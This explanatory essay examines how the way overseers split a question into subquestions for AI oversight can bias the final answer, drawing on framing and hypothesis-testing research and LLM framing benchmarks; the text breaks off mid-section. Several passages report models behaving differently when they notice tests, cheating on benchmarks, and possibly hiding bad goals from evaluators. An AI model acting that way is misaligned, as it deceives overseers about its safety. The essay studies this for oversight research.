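# How task decomposition carries the decomposer's framing biases into the answer

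## What a decomposer decides when splitting a question

Task decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller subquestions, answering each one separately, and combining the answers into an answer to the main question, a step called recombination. The person or model that splits the question is the decomposer, and the people or models that answer the subquestions are answerers. Since the late 2010s, AI safety researchers have proposed task decomposition as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge as a whole.

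A decomposer chooses the subquestions, and two sensible decomposers may choose differently. Their choices can determine the final answer even when every answerer is honest, competent and right. Survey researchers and psychologists call a simpler version of this problem the framing effect, where the way a question is asked changes the answer even though the facts stay the same. A decomposer asks many questions instead of one, and also chooses which ones to ask.

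### Why overseers split questions

A developer can train an AI system on a task only if there is a way to tell how well the system did. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, and calls them "beyond human scale". People could judge some of these tasks by waiting for the results, but feedback that takes years to arrive is of little use for training. Developers usually substitute something easy to measure that tends to go along with the real goal, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that strongly optimizes that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

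An overseer can split a question that is too big to answer or check directly into smaller ones. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, the overseer could ask which is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and the trade-off between paying now and paying later. After enough splits, the questions are small enough for a person to answer, or at least check.

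### Factored cognition and amplification

*Factored Cognition*, by the research non-profit Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. It starts from the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. That is enough time to look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but not to learn enough of an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a technical question about it. During those 15 minutes, you can now hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as able and motivated as you are and have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that you see their answers at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If each copy can call on 100 copies of its own, two steps give you about 10,000 assistants, and the process can continue.

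Factored cognition means solving a hard cognitive task through many small, mostly independent tasks, done by workers who see little of the whole. Ought's factored cognition hypothesis is, roughly, that people can recursively split any cognitive task into self-contained subtasks of about ten minutes each. If the main task is a hard physics problem, a subtask should be self-contained enough that a worker can finish it without seeing that problem or even knowing that it concerns physics. Ought tried out this conjecture on human volunteers, with limited success.

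Christiano and colleagues turned the same picture into a training method. To answer a question, a human expert, H, thinks of a useful subquestion, and a copy of an AI model, X, answers it. H reads the subanswer, thinks of another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. This process is called amplification because H with assistants is a more capable overseer than H alone. X then learns to predict what the team would answer, which makes it a better assistant in the next round of training. At the start, X answers at random, so H has to answer the question without useful help.

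Nothing outside this loop defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues write that the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of ...", so a bias in how H habitually splits questions becomes part of the objective X is trained on. To save H's time, the researchers train another model to imitate H's subquestions and H's way of combining the answers, and that model generates X's training data. Once trained, X answers directly without producing subquestions, so someone who later doubts an answer may have no list of subquestions to inspect.

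The method also only requires the subanswers to help somewhat. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, that is enough to train on, so a lopsided list of subquestions could easily be good enough.

### Two places for an error

In general terms, a decomposer turns a question Q into subquestions q1 to qn. The answerer of qi sees some context ci, which might be one page, a summary or the whole file, and returns a subanswer ai. A rule g turns the subanswers into an answer to Q. The rule may be a formula or a vote, or simply a person who reads the subanswers and makes up their mind. Let t1 to tn stand for the correct answers to the subquestions as the decomposer put them, and T for the true answer to Q. Then:

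```
total error      = g(a1, ..., an) − T
answerers' error = g(a1, ..., an) − g(t1, ..., tn)
remaining error  = g(t1, ..., tn) − T
```

The total error is the sum of the answerers' error and the remaining error. Better answerers, or closer checks on their work, reduce only the answerers' error.

Some questions can be split so that correct subanswers guarantee a correct answer. Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on five algorithmic tasks like this. In one, the model is given a fixed reshuffling σ of up to 64 items and must say where item x ends up after a given number of rounds. For an even number of rounds, the split is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). The first subquestion is where x lands after half the rounds, and the second is where an item starting from that position lands after the same number of rounds. The model learned all five tasks this way almost as quickly as it did from an answer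 key. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and the researchers note that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. No equation derives the answer to "Which transit design is better?" from answers about usefulness, cost and risk, so whoever combines those answers must decide how much each one counts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a similar distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They describe how a developer could wrongly come to believe that its next model is safe to deploy, either because individual pieces of research contain mistakes or because correct pieces are combined badly. Their concern about combination is shared uncertainty. If ten studies rest on the same unexamined assumption, a reader who treats them as independent will be overconfident. The remaining error is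 broader because it also includes the effect of leaving out a subquestion that matters.

Overseers can't compute the remaining error without knowing T, and they use decomposition mostly when they don't know it. They can, however, compare two decompositions of the same Q, using the same evidence and the same answerers for both. The difference between the two final answers is the decomposition effect. If every subanswer is correct, this effect equals the difference between the two remaining errors, because T cancels out. A large effect then means that at least one of the decompositions led to a wrong answer. A small effect is less informative, since both lists of subquestions may have the same gap.

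### One question, two splits

In an invented case, a developer asks, "Is this new AI model safe to release?" Its evidence includes 1,000 test runs, each of which gave the model an opportunity to do something harmful. In 700 runs, the model showed signs of noticing that it was being tested, and it acted harmfully in 7 of them. In the other 300, it showed no such signs, and it acted harmfully in 24. The developer will release the model if its skills and safeguards pass inspection and its rate of harmful action is below 5%. Two teams split the question as follows.

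| Subquestion | Correct answer | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model lack the skills for a large-scale attack? | Yes | included | included |
| Do the safeguards stop most harmful requests? | Yes | included | included |
| How often did the model act harmfully in the tests? | 31 of 1,000 runs, or 3.1% | included | absent |
| Could the model tell that it was in a test? | It showed signs of this in 700 runs | absent | included |
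| How often did it act harmfully when it showed no such signs? | 24 of 300 runs, or 8% | absent | included |
| Verdict | | release | do not release |

Every answer in the table is true, and both lists would look reasonable. Split A estimates that the model will act harmfully in 3.1% of ordinary use and split B estimates 8%, a decomposition effect of 4.9 percentage points. If the true rate turns out to be 6%, split A has a remaining error of −2.9 points and split B one of +2 points, errors that perfect answerers would not have reduced.

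Split B is not necessarily better, because the 300 runs may have been harder cases, in which the model would have acted harmfully more often whether or not it noticed the test. The model may also have noticed some tests without showing it. Real models do not all shift in the same direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a test prompt telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark, and the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's share only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but Anthropic found something similar by another method in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, damping the model's internal representations of being in a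 test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had limited effects elsewhere.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if the purpose was wrong. For models like these, a subquestion about test awareness could change a decision not to release the model into a decision to release it.

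Anyone who asks whether a model could tell it was being tested also needs to ask what the model did differently as a result, and developers do not always answer that second question. Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored as cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

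Real release assessments are structured much like the invented one. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic split the risk of sabotage by the model into eight pathways to catastrophe and added four general claims that weigh against all of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by an outside evaluation group, agrees that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible" and that low risk on all eight pathways would mean low risk overall. However, METR rated as "Uncertain" the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and its main disagreement concerns the model's awareness of being tested. METR could doubt this claim and still accept the conclusion because it weighed the evidence as a whole, including several weeks of public use without a major incident. If the conclusion had required all four claims to hold, the same ratings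 would have left it open.

### What splitting is good for

The alternative, holistic judgment, is to answer the main question directly. A person who does that also frames the question, but nobody else can see how. In Ought's later tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, the chief argument for decomposition is that it makes a language model's reasoning explicit, so people can supervise the steps as well as the final result.

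Smaller steps can also be easier to judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that turns a complex task into a tree of local choices. Users only pick or rank options at each point, so people without expertise can guide the work without understanding all of it. But their limited understanding also makes it hard for them to notice when the tree is missing a branch.

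How much easier the steps become depends on the question. A safety assessment might include the subquestion of how relevant an experiment is to the model being assessed, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues hold that decomposition is still useful as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the main task. They consider it an open question how far this is true of the hardest safety research.

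A written list of subquestions also lets outsiders object to how the decomposer split the question. Anthropic had listed the claims its assessment would depend on if it were to cover other models in the near future. METR asked it to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Reviewers would have struggled to spot that gap if Anthropic had given only a verdict of "low risk". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes "Threat modeling is sufficient" a separate claim, so checking the assessment includes checking whether the list is complete.

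### The choices

By the time a verdict on the release question comes back, the decomposer has made most or all of these decisions, sometimes without noticing:

- How to word each subquestion. "Did the safeguards work?" and "What got past the safeguards?" send an answerer to the same logs with different assumptions.
- Which subquestions to pick. Someone who expects the model to be safe may choose questions that a safe model would pass, though a dangerous one might pass them too.
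- What to leave out, as split A leaves out test awareness.
- How finely to divide each part. Cyberattacks might get one subquestion or six.
- In what order to ask. An answerer who has just read about an alarming failure may judge the next transcript more harshly.
- What context ci to give each answerer, including whether to mention that a release depends on the answer.
- Which rule g to use. The developer could require a pass on every subquestion, average the scores, or multiply a chain of probabilities.

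## Assumptions carried in the wording of a subquestion

The question "What got past the safeguards?" assumes that something did. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and it has to be true for the question to have an ordinary answer. Answering either yes or no to "Did the engineers find out why the safeguards failed?" accepts that they failed. Someone who thinks the safeguards held has to object to the question itself.

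Wording can also favour an answer without presupposing it. "Is this a fault in the test?" can be answered no, but it mentions only one possible explanation. A decomposer can describe the same result as a gain or as a loss. For example, a model that acts harmfully in 8% of runs can be described as behaving acceptably in 92%.

In the invented release assessment, the model showed signs of noticing the test in 700 runs and none in the other 300. A decomposer could word a subquestion about harmful actions in the two groups neutrally or in several loaded ways.

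| Wording | Honest answer | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the model act harmfully in runs with signs that it had noticed the test, and how often in the other runs? | 1% and 8% | Nothing beyond the two groups |
| How much did noticing the test reduce harmful actions? | From 8% to 1% | Noticing the test caused the difference |
| The other runs were just harder cases, correct? | That would fit the numbers | One explanation, offered for agreement |
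| In how many of the other runs did the model behave acceptably? | 276 of 300, or 92% | A description in terms of gains |
| In how many of the other runs did the model act harmfully? | 24 of 300, or 8% | A description in terms of losses |

"How much did noticing the test reduce harmful actions?" is probably the most dangerous of these, because the answer sounds like a finding even though the 300 runs may just have been harder cases. An answerer who receives only the two rates will subtract one from the other correctly, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. Whoever recombines the subanswers then reads that noticing the test cut harmful actions by seven percentage points, although nobody investigated whether it did.

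An answerer who sees only the subquestion has little basis for objecting to its assumptions. In factored cognition, one worker's answer often becomes part of another worker's question, so many of the premises an answerer receives are results that someone else worked out. From the subquestion alone, the answerer can't tell these results from the decomposer's guesses. The answer format may also make objecting harder, since a box for a percentage has no room for "the two groups may not be comparable".

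### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known evidence on gains and losses comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one group of 152 students, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

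Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the gambles are also the same, but this time only 22% chose the certain option.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. If v is the subjective value of a change, then roughly:

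```
gains:   v(+200) > 1/3 × v(+600)     the certain option looks better
losses:  v(−400) < 2/3 × v(−600)     the gamble looks better
```

The wording moves the reference point. "Saved" invites a comparison with 600 deaths, and "die" with none.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples but only about half as large as in 1981, with Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, falling from 1.13 to 0.60.

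Another experiment in the 1981 paper bears more directly on decomposition. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at once. In one, they chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, they chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens, but only 3% picked it. When the researchers showed another 86 students the combined options, all of them chose the better one.

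Neither choice looks like a mistake by itself, so an overseer who reviewed them one at a time would find nothing to correct. The students also had an advantage over separate answerers because they could see both decisions and were told to look at both before choosing.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Survey researchers have known about loaded wording for even longer. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, half the respondents heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Klein and colleagues report that 62% would not allow the speeches, but only 46% would forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75% and 54%, probably because it leaves out people who had no opinion.

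When Klein and colleagues replicated this effect, Cohen's d rose from 0.65 to 1.96, and the difference was significant in 97% of the samples. But the effect does not appear with every topic. In a 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic, who ran surveys for CBS News, considers double-digit differences the exception.

The experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* suggest that the choice between "forbid" and "allow" changes how people translate their attitudes into answers, rather than the attitudes themselves. "Forbid" is harsh and "allow" can suggest approval, so someone who dislikes a kind of speech but does not want it banned can honestly answer no both when asked whether to forbid it and when asked whether to allow it. A reader who takes "no, don't forbid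 it" to mean "allow it" misreads that answer. Recombining subanswers risks the same mistake whenever it keeps the yes or no and drops the question's wording.

The effect of a loaded word also depends on who is answering. In a 1974 survey, 65.8% of Americans would have let someone give a speech against religion, and 71.7% would have allowed that person "the freedom to speak". *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. The researchers' explanation is that the phrase raises support where freedom is an especially prominent value. If that's right, subtracting a standard amount won't correct for a loaded word.

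### Questions with a correct answer

Survey respondents report opinions, so it's hard to say which wording gives the wrong result. Most subquestions in a safety assessment, however, are about facts. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording changes language models' answers when the evidence they are given already determines the correct one.

The FramingQA benchmark contains 756 contexts: 294 from law, 200 from finance, 100 from medicine and 162 tasks for a simulated household robot. In one legal context, someone wants to bring a small-claims case against a national chain but does not know which office to name. The model must classify the legal issue. The correct answer is "courts", but "consumer" is a plausible wrong answer because the writer is unhappy with a shop. Domain experts set the correct answers and accepted or rejected variants of each question drafted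 by a language model. The evidence stays the same across variants, and each question is asked in a separate conversation so that earlier questions cannot influence the answer.

The researchers framed the questions at three levels:

- At the root level, the question names an option, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the propositional level, the question comes with a premise that points toward an option, such as "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently".
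- At the global level, the premise comes first and the question then names the option it points to.

Nine open models answered the legal, financial and medical questions. They came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the nine when they had to pick one of four options.

| Multiple-choice question | Accuracy |
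|---|---|
| Neutral | 55–62% |
| Favours the correct option, all levels | 70–90% |
| Favours a wrong option, all levels | 48–62% |
| Favours a wrong option, root level | 27.5–61.0% |
| Favours a wrong option, propositional level | 67.4–85.2% |
| Favours a wrong option, global level | 35.2–58.9% |

All nine models scored higher than on the neutral question when the wording favoured the correct option. When it favoured a wrong one, seven scored lower and the other two gained a point or two.

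The models did worse on yes/no questions, with average accuracy between 52% and 61%, where chance would give 50%. These questions included negated forms, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", so a model that agreed with both a claim and its denial would get one of them wrong. No model answered every yes/no variant of any context correctly. This standard is strict: a context has about 63 such variants on average, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently, would get them all right in only 4% of contexts. In multiple choice, which had fewer variants and no negations, the models answered every variant correctly in between 1.4% and 35.2% of contexts.

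### Why the question outweighed the premise

Naming a wrong option lowered accuracy far more than adding a premise that pointed to one. Part of the reason is probably that a premise gives the model one more thing to weigh against the rest of the case, while a named option changes the task from working out an answer to confirming or rejecting one. When a question had both, accuracy stayed close to the level for the named option alone. Eight of the nine models did slightly better with both than with just the named option, so the two effects are not additive.

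This comparison has a problem, however. Kim and colleagues describe the propositional level as a premise attached to a neutral question, but the templates in their appendix have the form "Is this A based on B?", where A is the correct option and B is evidence that favours a wrong one. Naming the correct option would explain why accuracy at this level was *higher* than on neutral questions, when a misleading premise would be expected to lower it. The result may show only that models tend to choose a named option when it conflicts with a premise. The 48–62% average would also understate the harm of naming a wrong answer, because a third of that average comes from questions that named the right one.

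Kim and colleagues ran the robot tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and found a smaller effect in the same direction. An instruction to put candles on a table began with either a fitting purpose ("For decoration") or an unfitting one ("For clearing the table"). At the root level, the robot completed 58% of the task with fitting purposes and 53% with unfitting ones.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models were misled less often by a question's wording. When the question named a wrong option, Llama 3.1 was right 34.3% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 61.0% at 70 billion, and the other model families also improved with size. The larger Llama also gained less from questions that named the correct option, which suggests that it relied more on the case and less on the wording. The text experiments tested only open models, which had to answer immediately in a few words, without step-by-step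 reasoning. Results for the small models may therefore be a poor guide to how frontier models perform when they reason before answering.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) also used open models, testing 14 on about 42,000 factual questions. A wrong opinion in the prompt lowered every model's accuracy, though larger models adopted it less often. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Taken literally, that question asks for the group's opinion, which the user has just stated, so some of the "errors" may be correct replies. Crediting the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Telling the model that its response would be used for a very important project had little effect.

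*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on 20 personal decisions such as what to call a cat. The models could answer only yes or no, and Parikh asked each question about both options to cancel out any preference for one option. On average, the models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, and 31% of the time when the prompt also mentioned the alternative, Willow. They answered yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time.

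Newer models in most families have become wary when a user choosing a cat's name asks, "Luna is the better choice, right?" Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with this wording than with the neutral question, but 14 points more often than with the neutral question when "maybe?" replaced "right?" Asking "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models therefore seem to resist a particular phrasing rather than leading questions in general. Since no cat name is correct, these figures measure how easily the models go along with a user, not how often they get facts wrong.

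In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about political issues such as immigration and gun control. When only the loaded terms changed, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", open models switched sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The closed models differed widely. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1%.

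In that study, premises influenced the open models' answers more than terminology did, moving them by 1.22 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.88. This doesn't necessarily contradict FramingQA. A legal case file contains evidence that can outweigh a premise, but when a model gets a bare question about immigration policy, the premise may be its only evidence. The opposing premises also differed in content, not just wording, so a model that responded to them was not always making a mistake. An answerer given a subquestion and one line of background is arguably closer to the political case than to the legal one.

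### Rejecting a false presupposition

Models differ widely in how often they reject questions that make no sense. The model-comparison platform Arena reports results for BullshitBench, a set of 100 incoherent questions that use real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%, and the weakest models only 2%. All three developers have since released newer models. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made detection worse. Arena suggests that training models to solve whatever they receive teaches them to put extra effort into answering a question rather than checking whether it makes sense.

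However, a decomposer's mistaken assumption will usually be plausible, which makes it harder to catch. In a benchmark of questions people asked on Reddit, about a quarter rest on a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that small open models answered these as fluently as the sound questions. Asking the models directly to check the premise helped little. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average soundness rating of 0.93 out of 1, and those with a false presupposition 0.84.

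Step-by-step reasoning helps models somewhat with plausible falsehoods. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests that ranged from neutral to insistent. Reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but even with reasoning they failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. The failure rate was 37–70% for the most insistent prompts, which demanded an article with evidence for the claim.

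The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, supported a false claim. In 43% of these, the models picked out supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. If an answerer does this with a false presupposition, the subanswer appears to give independent support for the decomposer's assumption.

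## Choosing questions that favour the expected answer

A decomposer can word every subquestion neutrally, get a true answer to each and still reach the conclusion they expected, because they chose what to ask about. In the release assessment, someone who thinks the model is safe might ask three neutral questions: whether it refused openly harmful requests, whether it followed its instructions and whether it explained its reasoning on request. But a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would probably pass all three, so the passes would hardly help to distinguish it from a safe model.

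### Interviewing a supposed extrovert

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, asked 58 women at the University of Minnesota to prepare an interview with a stranger. Some had to find out whether the stranger was an extrovert, others whether she was an introvert. Each woman picked 12 questions from a list of 26. Nine students had already classified 11 of the 26 as questions people would typically ask someone they knew to be an extrovert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" They had classified ten as questions for a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?", and the other five as neutral.

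The women testing for extroversion picked more of the extrovert questions, and those testing for introversion picked more of the introvert ones. Snyder and Swann then tried to remove this preference. They told some participants that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extroverts, and others that 23 were. Participants understood what this implied about the stranger but chose much the same questions either way. Offering a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions didn't remove the preference either. Only two of the 30 competitors picked equal numbers of extrovert and introvert questions.

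In another experiment, 40 pairs of strangers actually held the interview, and the interviewees were told to be informative, open and candid. Twelve judges, who did not know what the interviewers were testing, then listened to recordings of only the answers. They rated the people who had faced an interviewer testing for extroversion as more extroverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. Interviewees were randomly assigned to the type of interviewer, so the difference came from the questions.

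### What listeners concluded

The overall difference in that experiment was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the two groups were made up of different people. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, removed the second problem by having the same four women answer six extrovert questions and six introvert questions. Then 155 male students rated the women on a scale from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted). Students given only some background information rated them 4.40 on average. The rest heard part or all of an interview.

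| What the students heard | Introvert questions | Extrovert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |

Based on their answers alone, the same women's scores differed by about two points depending on which set of questions they answered. This could happen without anyone lying, because most people can remember times when they were sociable and times when they kept to themselves, and each set of questions asked for only one kind of memory.

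Hearing the questions as well as the answers made little difference. Students who heard only the questions recognised the bias in them, rating it 5.24 out of 7. Those who heard both rated it 4.38, no higher than students who had not heard the interview. Someone who recombines subanswers may make the same mistake even when they can see all the subquestions.

More surprisingly, the questions also influenced students who heard no answers. Swann and colleagues argue that this happens because people assume an interviewer has a reason for asking. In a second experiment, they told students that the interviewer had drawn the questions from a fishbowl. The questions alone then no longer influenced the ratings, but the answers still did.

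A decomposer usually writes subquestions instead of picking them from a list, and this seems to weaken the effect. In *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, Swann and Giuliano (1987) had 49 students write five questions each. Those testing for extroversion wrote an average of 3.5 questions that probed for it and 0.5 that probed for introversion. Those testing for introversion also asked more about extroversion than introversion, with averages of 2.3 and 0.8, so the hypothesis affected the balance of questions but didn't fully determine it. The students' questions were also easier to contradict than listed ones, since a question like "Would you be inclined to liven things up at a party?" can simply be answered "no".

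Another 68 students chose questions from a list, and their choices depended on how sure they were about the stranger's personality. Swann and Giuliano told some of them that a very accurate personality test had identified the stranger as an extrovert or an introvert. These students preferred questions that fitted the result, especially ones that were hard to contradict. Students who heard that the test was "wrong almost as often as it is right" showed no such preference. Snyder and Swann had found no effect of certainty, but their less certain participants had been given no evidence, which is a weaker reason for doubt. This bias is probably more of a concern when the decomposer is already convinced of the answer.

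### How much an answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer supports one hypothesis over another. For the release question, it compares how often a safe model would produce the answer with how often an unsafe one would:

```
likelihood ratio = P(answer | safe) / P(answer | unsafe)
new odds         = old odds × likelihood ratio
```

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model is safe and considers two subquestions. The pass rates here are invented.

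| | Did the model refuse openly harmful requests? | Did it behave acceptably when it showed no signs of noticing a test? |
|---|---|---|
| A safe model passes | 95% of the time | 80% of the time |
| An unsafe model passes | 90% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of safety after a pass | 51% | 80% |
| Probability of safety after a fail | 33% | 20% |

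The reviewer would need 26 independent passes on questions like the first to get as much evidence as one pass on the second. In practice, 26 would be too few, because the passes would not be independent if an unsafe model passed many of the questions by recognising that they were tests.

Psychologists call a question diagnostic if its answer is likely to shift the odds a lot. The psychologists Trope and Bassok, who questioned how general Snyder and Swann's result was, measured this using the likelihood ratio of each possible answer. They inverted any ratio below 1, so that evidence in either direction counted equally, and then averaged the ratios, weighted by how likely each answer is. The first question scores 1.13 and the second scores 4, where 1 would mean that the answer doesn't shift the odds at all.

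However, one answer to a question can be much more informative than the other, and an average doesn't show this. If the model fails the first question, the odds that it is safe fall by half, but if it passes, they rise by only 6%. In the experiments in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, people took some account of diagnosticity when they chose questions, but too little account of this difference when they interpreted the answers. A decomposer may therefore have a good reason to include the first question, because a failure would be alarming, but then treat a pass as equally strong evidence that the model is safe.

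To work out a likelihood ratio, the reviewer also has to ask how often an unsafe model would pass, and people sometimes skip that step. They look at several pieces of information about one hypothesis instead of finding out how a single piece bears on both. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) investigates this habit. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) dispute that the standard experiments on it reveal a reasoning bias, because most participants' choices largely match an optimal search strategy. Even if they are right, a reviewer who knows only that safe models pass 95% of the time can't tell whether a pass is evidence of safety.

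### When testing the expected case is sound

Trope and Bassok gave people lists of questions, some more diagnostic than others. Klayman and Ha (1987) report in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people in such studies choose reasonably diagnostic questions when they can. They still tend to choose questions where a "yes" would fit the hypothesis, such as "Are you shy?" when testing whether someone is an introvert. This does little harm if an extrovert would answer no. In one study, Trope and Bassok found this tendency only for extreme traits, such as being extremely polite rather than on the polite side.

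Swann and Giuliano replied that people choosing questions may not distinguish between diagnostic and confirming ones. In their third experiment, merely entertaining a belief made evidence likely to support it seem more diagnostic. If so, telling a decomposer to pick the most diagnostic subquestions would not remove the bias, because the subquestions that favour the decomposer's view would seem the most diagnostic.

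Klayman and Ha defend the habit of testing expected cases, which they call the positive test strategy. Its bad reputation comes partly from an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and tried sets such as 6, 8, 10. Wason said yes every time, because the rule was "increasing numbers". Only a set they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them their mistake.

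According to Klayman and Ha, this happened because the guess lay entirely inside the true rule, and many real problems are different. The release assessment can show why. Suppose an automated monitor flags 31 of the 1,000 test runs as harmful, which happens to be the true number, but only 20 of the flagged runs really are harmful. The monitor has then raised 11 false alarms and missed 11 harmful runs. A reviewer who wants to find its mistakes can look in either group:

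```
flagged runs:    11 mistakes in 31 runs   = 35%
unflagged runs:  11 mistakes in 969 runs  = 1.1%
```

Checking a flagged run (the positive test) is about 31 times as likely to expose a mistake as checking an unflagged one. More generally, if a share p of all runs is harmful and the monitor flags the same share, the positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose a mistake. It is therefore better whenever the thing under investigation occurs in fewer than half the cases, which Klayman and Ha think is usual.

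However, checking flagged runs finds false alarms, while checking unflagged runs finds missed harm. Klayman and Ha accept that someone screening for a serious infectious disease should worry more about missed cases. A release decision seems closer to that situation, since a false alarm mostly takes up a reviewer's time. But reading unflagged runs at random is a slow way to find missed harm. It would be better to take runs that reviewers already know are harmful and check whether the monitor flagged them. In this example, 35% of those checks would find a miss. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, because it starts from cases known to have the property of interest.

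They draw a similar conclusion about the interviews. It was reasonable to ask a supposed extrovert about extroverted behaviour, but it was a mistake to ask questions that introverts would answer similarly. They also describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenters called sets that fitted the rule DAX and all others MED, instead of answering yes or no. People treated DAX and MED as two separate hypotheses, tested each with cases they expected to fit, and did much better. Similarly, a decomposer who thinks the model is safe could write a second list of subquestions as if trying to show that it is unsafe.

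### Search terms as subquestions

People choose their own subquestions whenever they look something up online. The search engine answers with pages that match the search term, even if the term is one-sided. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examines the consequences in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

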